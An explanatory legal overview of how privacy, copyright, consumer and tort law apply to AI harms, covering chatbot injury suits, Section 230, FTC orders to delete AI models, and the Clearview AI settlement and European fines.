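# Legal accountability for AI harms under privacy, copyright and consumer law, and proposals for AI-specific liability

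## How the law makes companies answer for harm, and why AI cases rest on older statutes

Legal liability rules for AI determine when a company must answer for harm connected with an AI system, whether by paying the person hurt, paying a fine to the state, or stopping what it was doing. Little of this law mentions AI. Legislatures and courts made most of it for other things, such as personal data, books, advertising, libel and defective goods, and regulators and injured people have had to fit AI cases into it. The company that builds an AI system is its developer, and the company or person that puts it to use is its deployer. A hospital that licenses a chatbot for its patients is a deployer, while a company that runs its own chatbot for the public is both developer and deployer.

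### A lawsuit, step by step

Suppose a woman who takes a blood thinner asks a chatbot whether she can add ibuprofen for her back. The chatbot replies that a week of it is fine. She follows the advice, bleeds internally and spends nine days in hospital. In a real case, a Florida pastor has sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in a California state court, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He alleges that inaccurate medical advice led him to put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung.

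The woman's lawyer first looks for a cause of action, a legal ground for suing with elements that the claimant must prove. She might sue for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. She might also sue under product liability, a form of strict liability, which means she need not prove carelessness. She would have to show either a missing warning or a design defect, a flaw in the design that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. In practice, many courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits and asking whether a safer one was feasible, so a design defect claim can closely resemble a negligence claim. If the company advertised its chatbot as a reliable source of health advice, she might also sue under consumer protection law.

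Product liability applies only to products. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, told US senators that courts had left open for over a decade whether AI systems qualify as products (Arnold 2023, *AI Insight Forum*).

In a US federal court she also needs standing, which means she must show a concrete injury before a judge will hear the case. Internal bleeding plainly qualifies, but a complaint that the company had merely kept her medical questions longer than a statute allows might not. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), 8,185 people sued a credit bureau that had flagged them as possible matches for names on a government list of criminals. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them proceed, because the bureau had sent their reports to prospective creditors. A breach of a statute is therefore not enough by itself, even where Congress has given people a right to sue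 over it. The rule binds only federal courts, as the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* (2021) points out, so some of these claims can still go to state courts.

Four of the nine justices dissented, and *Standing and Privacy Harms* (Solove and Citron, 2021) argued that the majority had nearly nullified private enforcement of many privacy laws. The decision has already shaped AI litigation. Two news outlets, Raw Story and AlterNet, sued OpenAI for stripping author names and similar details from their articles before training on them. Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the suit in November 2024. She held that removing the details had no adverse effect that would support standing unless the articles were disseminated, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Raw Story Copyright, Training Lawsuit, for Now* (2024). The outlets have appealed, according to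 ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that tracks AI copyright cases.

The next step is fault, which in a negligence suit would depend largely on what the company knew or should have known. Its testers may have reported wrong answers about drug interactions, or nobody may have tested for them. The company will probably reply that it could not have foreseen this answer to this user. OpenAI has made a similar argument in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It contends that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Arnold worried more generally that when a system's abilities surprise even its developer, courts may treat the resulting harm as unforeseeable and impose no liability.

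Companies direct their staff in writing, and those records can help claimants prove what executives knew. Tucker (2023), in *Applying Torts to Juridical Persons*, gives the example of Wells Fargo, where internal messages showed that executives knew employees were opening accounts without customers' consent. The bank settled for $3 billion. Tucker adds that engineers can copy an AI system and rerun it exactly, which nobody can do with an employee, though a model's own explanation of its answer may be wrong.

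The woman must also prove causation by showing that she would not have taken the ibuprofen without the chatbot's answer, and the company will ask whether she read the leaflet in the box. If a pharmacy had built its own app on the developer's model, each company could blame the other. Deliberate misuse makes causation even harder to prove. Arnold noted that a court may treat a criminal's act as an intervening cause that ends the developer's liability, leaving the victim to sue someone who is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what a court awards or out of the court's reach.

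To estimate how often such claims would succeed, Cheong, Caliskan and Kohno (2024), in *Safeguarding human values*, assessed five imagined AI harms under seven bodies of US law, including defamation and product liability. They thought it "unlikely" that the law could hold the AI company accountable in 26 of the 35 pairings, and wrote "maybe" for the other nine. One "maybe" was for product liability in the scenario nearest to the woman's case, in which a user becomes obsessed with an AI replica of a former partner and self-harms. The three academics made these predictions before families began suing over chatbots and suicide, and their ratings show where lawyers expected difficulty more than what courts have since done.

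### Remedies, and who receives the money

If the woman wins, she usually receives compensation for her hospital bills, lost wages and pain. Other remedies serve other purposes, and any money they involve often goes to someone else.

| Remedy | Main purpose | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | To make good a proven loss | The claimant |
| Statutory damages: a sum per violation fixed by statute, owed without proof of actual loss | To compensate where loss is hard to measure, and to deter | The claimant, or the members of a class action |
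| Punitive damages: money beyond compensation | To punish and deter | The claimant, though some US states take a share |
| Civil penalty: a fine that a regulator or court imposes outside criminal law | To punish and deter | Normally the state |
| Injunction: a court order to stop or change conduct | To prevent further harm | Nobody |
| Model deletion order: an order to destroy an AI model built with unlawfully obtained data | To take away what the company gained | Nobody |

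Deterrence depends on companies expecting to pay, whoever receives the money. Economists would describe the problem as a market failure, because when an AI system hurts a third party, the developer does not bear the cost and so has less reason to spend money preventing the harm. A civil penalty can correct that incentive without compensating the person hurt. For example, a regulator could fine the chatbot company $10 million without any of it going to the woman in hospital.

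Many suits also end in a settlement, in which the company pays an agreed sum without a final court ruling on whether it was liable. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is the best-known AI example. Companies do not always pay an announced award, since they may win on appeal or have no assets in the country that fined them.

### Section 230 and text that a company's own system writes

Internet companies in the United States have a defence that could end the woman's case before a court considers fault. Under Section 230, which dates from 1996, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of content that others supply. If a Facebook user libels a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook. The protection covers only information from "another information content provider". The U.S. Code's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* defines a provider as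 anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information, so a service that helps to create the content can lose its protection. The section also does not affect intellectual property law, which is one reason copyright owners had a clearer legal path than people harmed by a chatbot.

Courts worked out the limits of Section 230 immunity long before ChatGPT. Many ask whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this test with several cases. Roommates.com was protected for an open text box in which users described the roommate they wanted, but not for a search system built to limit listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children. Google was protected when its automatic editing of a search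 result made a man appear to have been involved in an indecency case. A site that paid researchers to obtain confidential telephone records was not protected.

A chatbot could fall on either side. It composes its own sentences, and the assurance about ibuprofen may not appear on any web page, so it is hard to name another person who provided it. The opposing argument is that a language model works from other people's text in response to a user's prompt, and so resembles search results or autocomplete suggestions, which courts have protected. Some scholars place AI products on a spectrum between a search engine and what they call a "creative engine". On that view, a company whose chatbot reproduced a health website word for word would have a better defence than one whose chatbot made up the advice.

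Most informed opinion is that Section 230 does not protect companies from liability for what their AI generates. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court argument in 2023 that the section does not cover AI-generated text, GZERO Media reported. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the section, agrees, according to Reason. Character.AI, a chatbot company, did not raise the defence in a suit that Fortune (2025) covered.

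On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal trial court in northern California decided two cases about scam advertisements for Chinese penny stocks on Meta's platforms. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that Meta's generative AI tool had written some of the false text. Seeborg rejected Meta's Section 230 defence at that stage, reasoning that a service may structure what its users provide but may not "create the information itself" (quoted in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, Tushnet's blog, 2026). He dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta* because the claimants objected only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, not that Meta had helped write them.

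Seeborg also refused to accept that Meta did not know about the fraud because only software had reviewed the advertisements. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, faults him for passing too quickly over the hard question of when a company "knows" what only its software has reviewed.

In June, less than three months after the investors' success, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* as well. He reasoned that if Meta had helped write the false statements, the suit was really about misstatements that led people to buy securities, and a 1998 federal act bars class actions of that type under state law. A claimant who gets past Section 230 must still prove the rest of the case.

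Trial courts made all of these rulings before any trial, based on what the claimants alleged. By July 2026, lawyers at the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson saw judges growing more reluctant to dismiss such cases under Section 230. The defence still works where AI does not write the disputed content. Crowell & Moring, another firm, cites a 2024 ruling that the social network X kept its protection even though it used generative AI to moderate posts.

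### Why privacy, copyright and consumer law came first

Unlike the woman's suit, a complaint that a company copied books, scraped photographs of faces or advertised something untrue does not require anyone to explain why a model produced a particular sentence. Privacy, copyright and consumer statutes regulate collecting, copying and advertising, which leave records such as datasets, download logs and saved web pages.

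Several of these statutes also do not require proof of loss. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a data protection authority can fine a company for using personal data unlawfully even if nobody lost money. US copyright law lets the owner of a registered work claim statutory damages, which are counted per work. At the ordinary minimum of $750 per work, damages for copying 100,000 works would total $75 million.

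*TransUnion* reduces this advantage for private claimants in federal court, especially in privacy cases. It affects regulators less, because they can act without an injured client. Data protection authorities in Europe, and the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general in the United States, already had investigators and legal powers when chatbots arrived.

In *Why AI Harm Escapes Accountability in the New Information Economy*, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone observes that companies generally answer for data practices only when they break a promise in a privacy policy or skip a required step. This makes these laws easy to enforce, but it also means that companies often aren't held accountable for harm from what an AI system later infers about people. By contrast, he notes, a driver who kept to the speed limit can still be liable in negligence for hitting a pedestrian.

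His criticism points to a distinction found in nearly every AI case, between wrongs in how a company built or sold a system and harms caused by what the system does. Unlawful copying is complete before anyone uses the system, and a false advertisement is wrongful even if the product never hurts anyone. Dangerous medical advice, a false accusation or a fabricated sexual image arises only when the system runs. Design defect claims concern how the product was made, but they belong in the second group because the claimant has no case until the product injures someone. The older statutes are strongest against wrongs in building and selling. For harms caused by what systems do, claimants depend mostly on negligence, product liability and defamation, and they face all the difficulties of the woman's lawsuit.

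Statutes written for AI have not closed that gap. The EU AI Act, in force since 2024, imposes duties such as documentation and risk management, which authorities enforce with fines. A person who suspects a breach may complain to a national authority, but the Act itself gives her no right to damages, so she must seek them under other law. California's SB 53 likewise focuses on duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

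Commentators disagree about whether the remaining law is good enough. Some lawyers think ordinary tort law, the general law of civil wrongs, will adapt case by case as it has to earlier technologies, and Arnold, who wants reform, accepts that parts of it will work well unchanged. Tucker is more doubtful, because technology makes injuries easy to inflict while trials remain expensive. He prefers rules like the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which gave banks and merchants a reason to build fraud detection by moving most of the cost of card fraud to them from customers.

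Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, that victims can already seek compensation under existing law, but that it is uncertain whether that law can deal adequately with harm from general-purpose AI. They are uncertain because people outside a company can rarely trace an injury to a particular design choice, and because developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility. The growing use of AI agents, which carry out tasks with less human oversight, adds to their doubt.

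## The US Federal Trade Commission's orders to delete AI models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US government's main consumer protection agency. Since 2019 it has ordered at least ten companies to destroy any AI models they had built with certain customer data. The first orders dealt with companies that had gathered the data improperly. In 2023 the FTC used the same remedy against a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had led staff to accuse innocent customers. Scholars have since questioned whether deletion suits that kind of harm.

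### Why the FTC turned to deletion

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A deceptive practice misleads consumers about something that matters to them, such as when an app promises to delete photos and then keeps them. An unfair practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

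These definitions are broad, but the FTC's power to obtain money is limited. It cannot obtain a civil penalty for a company's first violation of Section 5, as Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, three lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, explained in 2022. It can obtain one when a company breaks an earlier order, which is how it fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, or when a company violates certain other statutes.

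For decades the FTC worked around this limit by asking federal courts to make companies refund customers or give up their profits. It relied on Section 13(b) of the Act, which allows courts to issue permanent injunctions. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), which concerned a $1.27 billion order against a payday lender, the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) does not authorise such payments. The FTC can still recover money for consumers in other ways, but these are slower and narrower. Unless the company broke a specific FTC rule, the agency must generally win an administrative case and then persuade a court that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

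A deletion order is neither a fine nor a refund, so it avoids the limits on both. The legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues in *The Deletion Remedy* (2025) that *AMG* does not affect this remedy, because deletion involves no payment and prevents future use of a model. No court has ruled on the point. Almost every company that received a deletion order had agreed to it in a settlement, and Gesser and colleagues note that the FTC can often get settlement terms that a court might refuse to impose.

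Margot Kaminski, a law professor who reviewed the debate for Jotwell in 2025, suspects that FTC commissioners were trying to replace the tools they had lost. The dates only partly support this, because the FTC issued its first deletion order in 2019 and announced its second in January 2021, three months before the *AMG* decision. Before these orders, according to *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Goland, 2024), the FTC made companies delete improperly obtained data but let them keep what they had built with it. Commissioner Rohit Chopra objected to that practice in 2019, when the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube but let it keep an algorithm trained on the data. The FTC therefore seems to have first ordered deletion to stop companies from profiting from such models, and *AMG* probably helps to explain why deletion became routine afterwards.

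### Three orders over data collection

The first order was against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used a Facebook app to collect profile information about the app's users and their Facebook friends, more than 50 million people. The app told users it would not collect identifiable information, but it collected their Facebook IDs. The company reportedly used the data to build psychological profiles of voters. The FTC treated the false assurance as deception under Section 5. In November 2019 it ordered the company to delete the data and "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part, from" it.

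The order imposed no fine and had little practical effect on Cambridge Analytica. As Lee (2025) notes in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, the company had shut down in 2018 and did not oppose the case. The order's phrase "in whole or in part" mattered more, because the FTC used similar language in later orders.

Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photos. In 2017 it added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them, and it used customers' photos to develop facial recognition technology for the app and for business clients. The company implied on its website that face recognition would stay off unless a user turned it on, but it was on by default, and until April 2019 only users in Texas, Illinois, Washington State and the European Union could turn it off. The company also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them.

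The FTC again alleged deception under Section 5. In the 2021 settlement, Everalbum agreed to delete those photographs and the numerical face templates it had made without users' consent. It also had to destroy any models or algorithms developed even partly with users' photographs or face data. Chopra welcomed the loss of "the fruits of its deception". Everalbum paid no penalty.

The third case involved WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, which owned Kurbo, a weight-management service for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that Kurbo had violated the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act by collecting children's personal information without properly notifying parents or obtaining verifiable consent, and by keeping it longer than necessary. That law does allow a fine for a first violation. In March 2022 WW and Kurbo agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million, delete the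 data they held without parental consent, and destroy any models or algorithms built with it.

The early orders gave companies 90 days or less to comply. In May 2023 the FTC announced similar settlements with Edmodo, an education platform, and Ring, a home camera company owned by Amazon. But it did not always demand that companies delete their models. That month it also accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa devices and using them to improve speech recognition. The settlement barred Amazon from using deleted recordings to build or improve models, but Wilf-Townsend notes that it let the company keep the models it already had.

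### Rite Aid and harm from using a system

Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition technology from two vendors to identify suspected shoplifters. It built a database of "persons of interest", and the system alerted staff when a customer on camera appeared to match someone in it. According to the FTC, Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before using it, control the quality of the images, train staff properly or track false matches.

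Rite Aid employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false facial recognition match. They also called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her with an image of someone described as "a white lady with blonde hair". One face in the database set off alerts in California, Michigan and New York within 24 hours. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but most of the stores using the system were in areas where they were not.

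In December 2023 the FTC alleged that Rite Aid's use of a facial recognition system was an unfair practice under Section 5 of the FTC Act, the first time it had made that claim about a company's use of AI. Rite Aid paid no fine but accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition. It also agreed to delete the photographs and videos it had collected while operating the system, along with any models or algorithms derived from them, and to tell third parties that had received the images to do the same.

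Every earlier deletion order had rested on a claim that the company obtained or handled data unlawfully. In Rite Aid's case, the unlawful conduct was how the company used a system, and the FTC did not allege that collecting the images was itself illegal. The order still targeted any models that might have been built from Rite Aid's images, and it did not tell the vendors to destroy the software that had produced the false matches.

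Lee concludes that the remedy did not fit the harm. She argues that with a perfectly accurate and unbiased system, Rite Aid would still have watched non-white customers more closely and employees would still have gone further than the alerts recommended. Deleting a model changes neither of those practices. The monitoring programmes and complaint procedures that the FTC also required seem better suited to changing them.

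She also doubts that the deletion requirement cost Rite Aid anything, since the company was not in the business of developing AI models. Similarly, if a data supplier breaks the law but assures the developer of another company's model that everything is in order, deletion destroys the developer's investment and may cost the supplier nothing.

Deleting a model could also harm other businesses, because many products now run on a few large general-purpose models. Lee gives the example of a tool for screening job applicants that discriminates against women and an email summariser that works well, both built on the same language model. Destroying the model because of the screening tool would also disable the summariser. An injunction against the discriminatory use, or further training to correct it, would not affect the summariser.

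Lee thinks deletion is appropriate in some cases, such as that of Cambridge Analytica, which had gathered the data to build its profiling tools. She thinks it would also have suited an Amazon recruitment tool that marked down applications containing the word "women's". The tool had only one foreseeable use, and Amazon could not be sure that editing it would remove the bias, so the company scrapped it voluntarily.

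### Is deletion out of proportion?

Wilf-Townsend mainly objects to the phrase "in whole or in part", which he calls a "no bad bytes" rule. Read literally, it requires a company to destroy a model trained on any unlawful data, however little that data contributed. He calculates that Shakespeare's complete works would make up about one eleven-millionth of the text reportedly used to train GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. If using them had been unlawful, an order in the FTC's usual terms would require OpenAI to destroy the whole model.

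FTC officials have called the remedy "algorithmic disgorgement", after the traditional remedy that makes wrongdoers surrender their profits. Courts limit disgorgement to profits that they can trace to the wrong. If an embezzler buys a house with $100,000 of an employer's money and the house rises in value to $150,000, the employer may be able to claim the house. If the embezzler instead put the money towards a $10 million office block, the employer could claim a share of the building but could not have it demolished.

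Wilf-Townsend is especially worried about private lawsuits. A regulator can decide not to seek deletion in a minor case, but someone with a small claim could threaten a company's most valuable asset and demand a settlement far larger than the harm. He proposes that courts first estimate how much of a model's value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion would usually be appropriate. If not, courts should consider whether the company broke the law knowingly, how much harm the model would continue to cause, how deletion would affect the public, and whether a milder remedy would work.

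He compares this to the law on buildings that extend over a property boundary. Courts often let such a building stand and award the neighbour money if the builder made an honest mistake, the intrusion is slight and removal would be very expensive. Kaminski replies in Jotwell that estimating the value of unlawful data could remove one of the main advantages of deletion, which is that nobody has to put a price on the data.

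Defenders of model deletion argue that fines are a weak penalty, because a company that can pay a fine and keep the model may still profit from breaking the law. Deletion "actually goes for the money," Meredith Whittaker, a former FTC adviser, told the news site CyberScoop, because data and models are what large technology companies value most (CyberScoop's *The FTC's biggest AI enforcement tool*, 2023). Deleting only the original data may not stop the harm, because a model can retain some of that data. Researchers at Google extracted more than 10,000 passages of training data, word for word, from ChatGPT.

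Deletion orders also give companies a reason to keep track of which data went into which model. Ben Winters, then a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, told CyberScoop that a company without good records might have to delete more than it otherwise would.

The two sides partly agree. Wilf-Townsend accepts that deletion was arguably reasonable in some or all of the FTC's cases so far, because specialised models such as Everalbum's probably owed much of their value to the disputed data. His objection is strongest for large general-purpose models, and no known FTC deletion order has destroyed one.

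### An example: 1% unlawful data

Suppose a company spends $100 million training a general-purpose chatbot. Private messages from 200,000 users of a counselling app make up 1% of the training text, although the company had promised never to use them. The chatbot earns a profit of $20 million a month and should stay competitive for another two years, for a total of $480 million. Training a replacement without the messages would cost another $100 million and take six months. For now, assume that the replacement would earn the same monthly profit until the same date.

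| Remedy | Cost to the company | Effect on the app's users |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the model within 90 days, with no replacement | $420 million: 21 months of lost profit | The model can reveal messages for up to 90 days; no payment |
| Delete within 90 days and train a replacement | $160 million: $100 million for training and three months of lost profit | The model can reveal messages for up to 90 days; no payment |
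| Train the replacement first, then delete | $100 million | The model can reveal messages for six months; no payment |
| Keep the model and pay users 1% of its expected profit | $4.8 million | The model can reveal messages indefinitely unless filters prevent it; $24 each |

A company with enough money would train a replacement, so a 90-day deletion order would cost it $160 million, about 33 times as much as the payment. A start-up that could not raise another $100 million might close. Letting the company retrain before deleting the model would save it $60 million, but users would face the risk of exposure for three more months.

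The $4.8 million figure assumes that all the training data is equally valuable, but the share of unlawful data can be a poor guide to what the company gained from it. If the messages made the chatbot unusually good at counselling, and this ability brought in a quarter of its profit, a payment based on value would be $120 million, or $600 per user. Because the replacement would lose the customers this ability attracted, deletion would cost about $250 million, only about twice the payment.

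A payment equal to the gain may also be too small to deter. If regulators catch only one such company in ten, a company that expects to gain $4.8 million would pay $480,000 on average. Wilf-Townsend accepts that penalties can reasonably exceed the harm when many offenders escape. Multiplying the payment by ten would give $48 million, still less than a third of the cost of deletion.

However, the FTC could not impose a $48 million fine for a first violation of Section 5, and since *AMG* it could not use Section 13(b) to recover the $4.8 million. Deletion is harsher than it needs to be in this example, but it may be the only costly remedy the FTC could seek in court without going through the slower procedure.

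Machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch, may eventually be a cheaper option. Wilf-Townsend and Lee both consider it promising, but in 2025 they still considered the methods immature. Wilf-Townsend notes that the methods removed information imperfectly and could make a model perform worse.

### Rytr and the FTC's change of course

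The FTC finalised two more deletion orders in January 2025, against the location-data companies Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics. President Donald Trump took office a week later. In July his administration's AI Action Plan told the agency to review its past orders and to seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

The first order cancelled under the plan was against Rytr, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that could draft customer reviews, and some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of them. In September 2024 the FTC included Rytr in "Operation AI Comply", a set of actions against five companies (Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*). The agency alleged that the service was unfair and gave subscribers the means to deceive shoppers. Rytr settled, and the resulting order banned it from offering any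 service for writing reviews but did not require it to delete any models.

On December 22, 2025, the FTC set the whole order aside with Rytr's consent. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains that the original complaint had not described a violation of Section 5. The agency had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive marketing itself, that it knew its customers were deceiving anyone, or even that anyone had published the reviews. Andrew Ferguson, who has since become chairman, voted against the case in 2024 and argued that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils and printers.

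The law firm Hogan Lovells expects the FTC to require evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*). The agency might still be able to bring a case like the one against Rite Aid, in which it described customers whom staff had searched or reported to the police. The reasoning also doesn't undermine orders based on broken promises about data. The FTC said it would keep pursuing companies that use AI to break the law or that mislead customers about what their AI can do. It cited as an example its January 2025 order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". The Rytr decision makes it harder for the FTC to hold a developer responsible for what customers might do with a general tool.

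Other authorities can now order deletion too. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said those regulators could order a company to erase an AI model developed with unlawfully processed data. In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator told Alipay to destroy a model that predicted which people were likely to run short of money. Alipay had built the model with data about KakaoPay users, after KakaoPay transferred some 40 million people's information to it without proper consent.

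Texas asked a court to make Meta destroy algorithms trained on unlawfully collected facial data, but the 2024 settlement did not require this. State attorneys general have since brought consumer protection suits over chatbots. The *New York Times* has asked for the destruction of OpenAI models trained on its articles. Anthropic's copyright settlement required the company to destroy pirated book files but not its models.

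## Privacy penalties against Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, has faced privacy suits across the United States and about €100 million in European fines. The people whose photographs it collected have so far received nothing from the main American case, and there is no public sign that the company has paid any of the fines.

Clearview sells access to "a search engine for faces", as Judge David Hamilton's opinion in *In re Clearview AI* (2026) describes it. The company copies photographs from public web pages, including social media, and uses AI to turn each face into a "facial vector", a numerical description of its geometry. A police officer can upload a picture of a stranger and get other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages where they appeared. Those pages may reveal the person's name, friends, religion or politics. By March 2025 the database held more than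 60 billion images, according to the National Law Review.

For most people in the database, the harm is that strangers can now identify them from a photograph. Police searches have harmed some people further. An Indiana police officer secretly used Clearview to look up social media users unconnected to any investigation. In 2022 police in Georgia jailed Randal Quran Reid for several days over thefts in Louisiana, where he said he had never been, after a Clearview search wrongly identified him. The company emphasises the benefits. In October 2026 it announced that an operation on Long Island had located 34 missing children and teenagers (Clearview AI's *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location*).

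### Illinois's price per violation

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, requires private companies to inform people in writing and obtain their written consent before collecting their fingerprints, voiceprints or face scans. Clearview had not asked anyone for consent, but it argued that the First Amendment protects its use of public photographs. In 2021 an Illinois state judge refused to dismiss a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) on that ground.

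The Act lets people sue for statutory damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or for their actual loss if that is greater. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that they do not have to show any injury beyond the violation itself.

In 2023 the same court held that every scan was a separate violation, which multiplied the damages a company could owe. One railway worker, Reginald Clay, alleged that Union Pacific had required about 1,500 scans of his fingerprint. At $5,000 per scan, he could have claimed $7.5 million (Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*). In 2024 the legislature amended the Act so that a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method owes that person "at most, one recovery" (Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/20*).

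On April 1, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, ruled in Clay's case that the amendment applies to suits that were already pending when it passed. The court reasoned that the amendment changed only the damages available, not the standards of liability, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* reported that lawyers expect settlements to shrink as a result. However, Illinois's own courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of a state law.

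Even one payment per person would total far more than Clearview could afford. Suppose its database includes 10 million of Illinois's roughly 13 million residents. At $1,000 each, it would owe $10 billion, and at $5,000 each, $50 billion. The claimants' lawyers valued the company at about $225 million in January 2024. Damages at the lower rate would reach that value once about 225,000 people had won, fewer than 2% of the state's residents. If a court could sell the company for its full value and divide the money equally among all 10 million, each would receive about $22.50.

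The same statute is a more serious threat to a rich company. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) reports that an Illinois class action over face scans in iPhone photographs could cost Apple up to $32.5 billion. Apple could pay that amount, which is equivalent to $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people.

### A settlement paid in shares

Lawsuits against Clearview followed a *New York Times* investigation in January 2020, and a judicial panel sent eleven of them to one federal court in Illinois. The proposed class covered everyone in the United States whose face was in the database. Residents of Illinois, California, New York and Virginia formed subclasses because their states' laws gave them additional claims. Everyone else relied mainly on unjust enrichment, a claim that a company should give up what it unfairly gained at another's expense.

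The first settlement talks failed because Clearview could not afford a large cash payment. The mediator, a retired federal judge who had seen its accounts, said Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. Winning at trial might not have helped the class, because some of Clearview's lenders held security over its assets and would have been paid first in a bankruptcy (Schaack 2025, *Injury Equity*).

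The two sides therefore agreed on a payment linked to Clearview's future value. The class would receive the value of a 23% stake, worth about $51.75 million at the January 2024 valuation, if Clearview sold shares to the public or another company bought it. A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the stake to an investor. If neither happened, the master could demand 17% of the company's revenue since the court's final approval, but only until September 30, 2027.

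Each Illinois claimant would receive ten shares of the money, each claimant from California, New York or Virginia five, and every other claimant one. If 1% of people in every state had claimed, each claimant would have received about $71 in Illinois, $35 in the other three named states, and $7 in the rest of the country from a $51.75 million payment, before lawyers' fees.

Schaack sees some advantages in this design. It gives lawyers a reason to sue start-ups that have little cash, and the payment grows with the company, so it roughly rises with the harm if more customers mean more searches of people's faces. But the class also profits when the business it sued expands, and its lawyers have less reason to demand limits on that business. The settlement contained no such limits. Schaack recommends that courts apply a presumption against approving settlements of this kind.

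All eight original class representatives refused to agree to the settlement, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four others. Twenty-two states and Washington, D.C. also objected. In a later court filing, a coalition of states argued that the settlement should at least let people nationwide opt out of the database, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025). Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman nevertheless approved the settlement in March 2025. Two class members from outside the four named states, represented by the campaign group Public Citizen, appealed.

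### Why the Seventh Circuit vacated it

On July 13, 2026, the Seventh Circuit cancelled the approval, but it did not object to paying people in equity. Hamilton, writing for three judges, reasoned that the realistic alternative was a substantial risk of bankruptcy, in which the class might have recovered almost nothing. The stake's value might rise or fall.

The judges also thought a settlement could be fair without restricting Clearview's business. Only the Illinois residents had claims under the Illinois Act, and the ACLU had already obtained an injunction under it. The nationwide claim for unjust enrichment was speculative, partly because the photographs Clearview had taken were already public and the law differs between states. The company was unlikely to give up its business model voluntarily, so an injunction would almost certainly have required a trial.

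The objectors had also argued that it was unfair to make people's compensation depend on the growth of the practice they had sued to stop. Hamilton gave this argument little weight because the objectors had not identified any statute that Clearview's current business clearly violated. He added that legislatures should decide whether to allow that business.

The settlement failed because nobody had negotiated solely for the people who would receive one share. Every representative who approved it also belonged to a subclass that would receive five or ten shares, so they stood to gain from a lower payment to everyone else. In the example above, a ratio of 5:3:1 would have raised the nationwide payment from $7 to almost $10 and cut the Illinois payment from $71 to about $49. Hamilton accepted that Illinois residents probably deserved more because their claims were stronger. But without separate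 representatives and lawyers for the nationwide group, the court could not tell whether the ten-to-one ratio was fair.

The judges also called the replacement of all eight representatives a potential "red flag", and noted that Coleman had not examined Clearview's revenue, which determined what the cash option was worth. The two sides may negotiate a similar settlement with proper representation, settle on other terms or go to trial. No new agreement had been reported by early December 2026.

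### European fines and the problem of collecting them

The GDPR requires a legal basis for using personal data and gives extra protection to biometric data used to identify people. Regulators in four EU countries found that Clearview had broken these rules. The United Kingdom, which kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, also fined Clearview.

| Country | Year | Fine | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
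| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million (about €9 million) | Under appeal |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| France | 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
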